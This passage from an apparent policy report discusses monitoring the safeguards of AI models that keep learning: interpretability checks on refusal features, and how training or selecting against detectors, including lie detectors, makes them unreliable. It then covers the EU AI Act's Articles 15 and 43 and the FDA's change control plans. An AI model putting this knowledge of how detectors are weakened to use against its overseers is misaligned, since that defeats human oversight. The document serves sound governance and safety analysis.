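Evaluators could also look inside the model to see whether the mechanisms behind its safeguards are still there. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compares this with checking that a car's brakes are still connected after its engine has changed. If researchers knew that 50 internal features produced refusals, they could check those features after every batch of training instead of asking the model thousands of questions. They might also find damage before it affected the model's answers, as measuring the log-odds would in the earlier example.

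These tools are not yet mature. Current methods describe a fixed model, but evaluators would need to follow a mechanism as training changes it. A feature might move to other weights and still work, which would cause a false alarm. It might also stay in place after the rest of the network has stopped using it. Outside evaluators also often lack access to a model's weights.

Developers should probably not train directly against the results of such checks. In Clymer and colleagues' simulation, this made the detector unreliable. They also cite a study in which training against lie detectors made the detectors less effective. However, keeping a check out of training does not remove the problem entirely, because a developer who discards every version that fails the check is still selecting for versions that pass it, including any with faults it cannot detect.

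### How the law treats systems that keep learning

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that existing rules, including the European Union's 2024 AI Act, assume a clear line between development and deployment. This is broadly true, but the Act has two provisions on systems that keep learning. Both apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in some regulated products and in decisions such as who gets a loan. A bank's model for predicting loan defaults would normally count as high-risk, but the Act's credit category excludes systems for detecting financial fraud.

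Under Article 15, if a high-risk system continues to learn after release, its provider must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's future inputs. The provider must also take measures against any such loops. The lending model that helps cause the defaults it predicts is an example.

Article 43 requires a high-risk system to go through a conformity assessment before release and again after any "substantial modification". The assessment checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. For a system that continues to learn, a change does not count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance and included it in the technical documentation at the first assessment. A provider can therefore obtain approval for a range of future versions. An unplanned change counts as substantial if it affects the system's compliance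 or its intended purpose. In principle, an unexpected loss of safeguards would require a new assessment, but someone would have to detect the loss first.

The Act as adopted set starting dates of August 2, 2026 for most high-risk systems and August 2, 2027 for those in regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028.

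The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a similar approach for medical devices. Congress gave it the authority in 2022 to approve predetermined change control plans, and in December 2024 the FDA issued final guidance on these plans for devices that use AI. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the device with its plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. The plan can include automatic updates, but the device's intended use must stay the same.

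For example, a manufacturer might plan to retrain a model on images from new scanners and release the new version only if it detects at least as many tumours in a fixed set of scans as the old one. The regulator has approved the terms of this test in advance. This approach suits a device with one purpose and a clear measure of success. A general-purpose chatbot has too many uses for anyone to list the acceptable changes in the same way, and few developers would have thought to include emergent misalignment in a plan.
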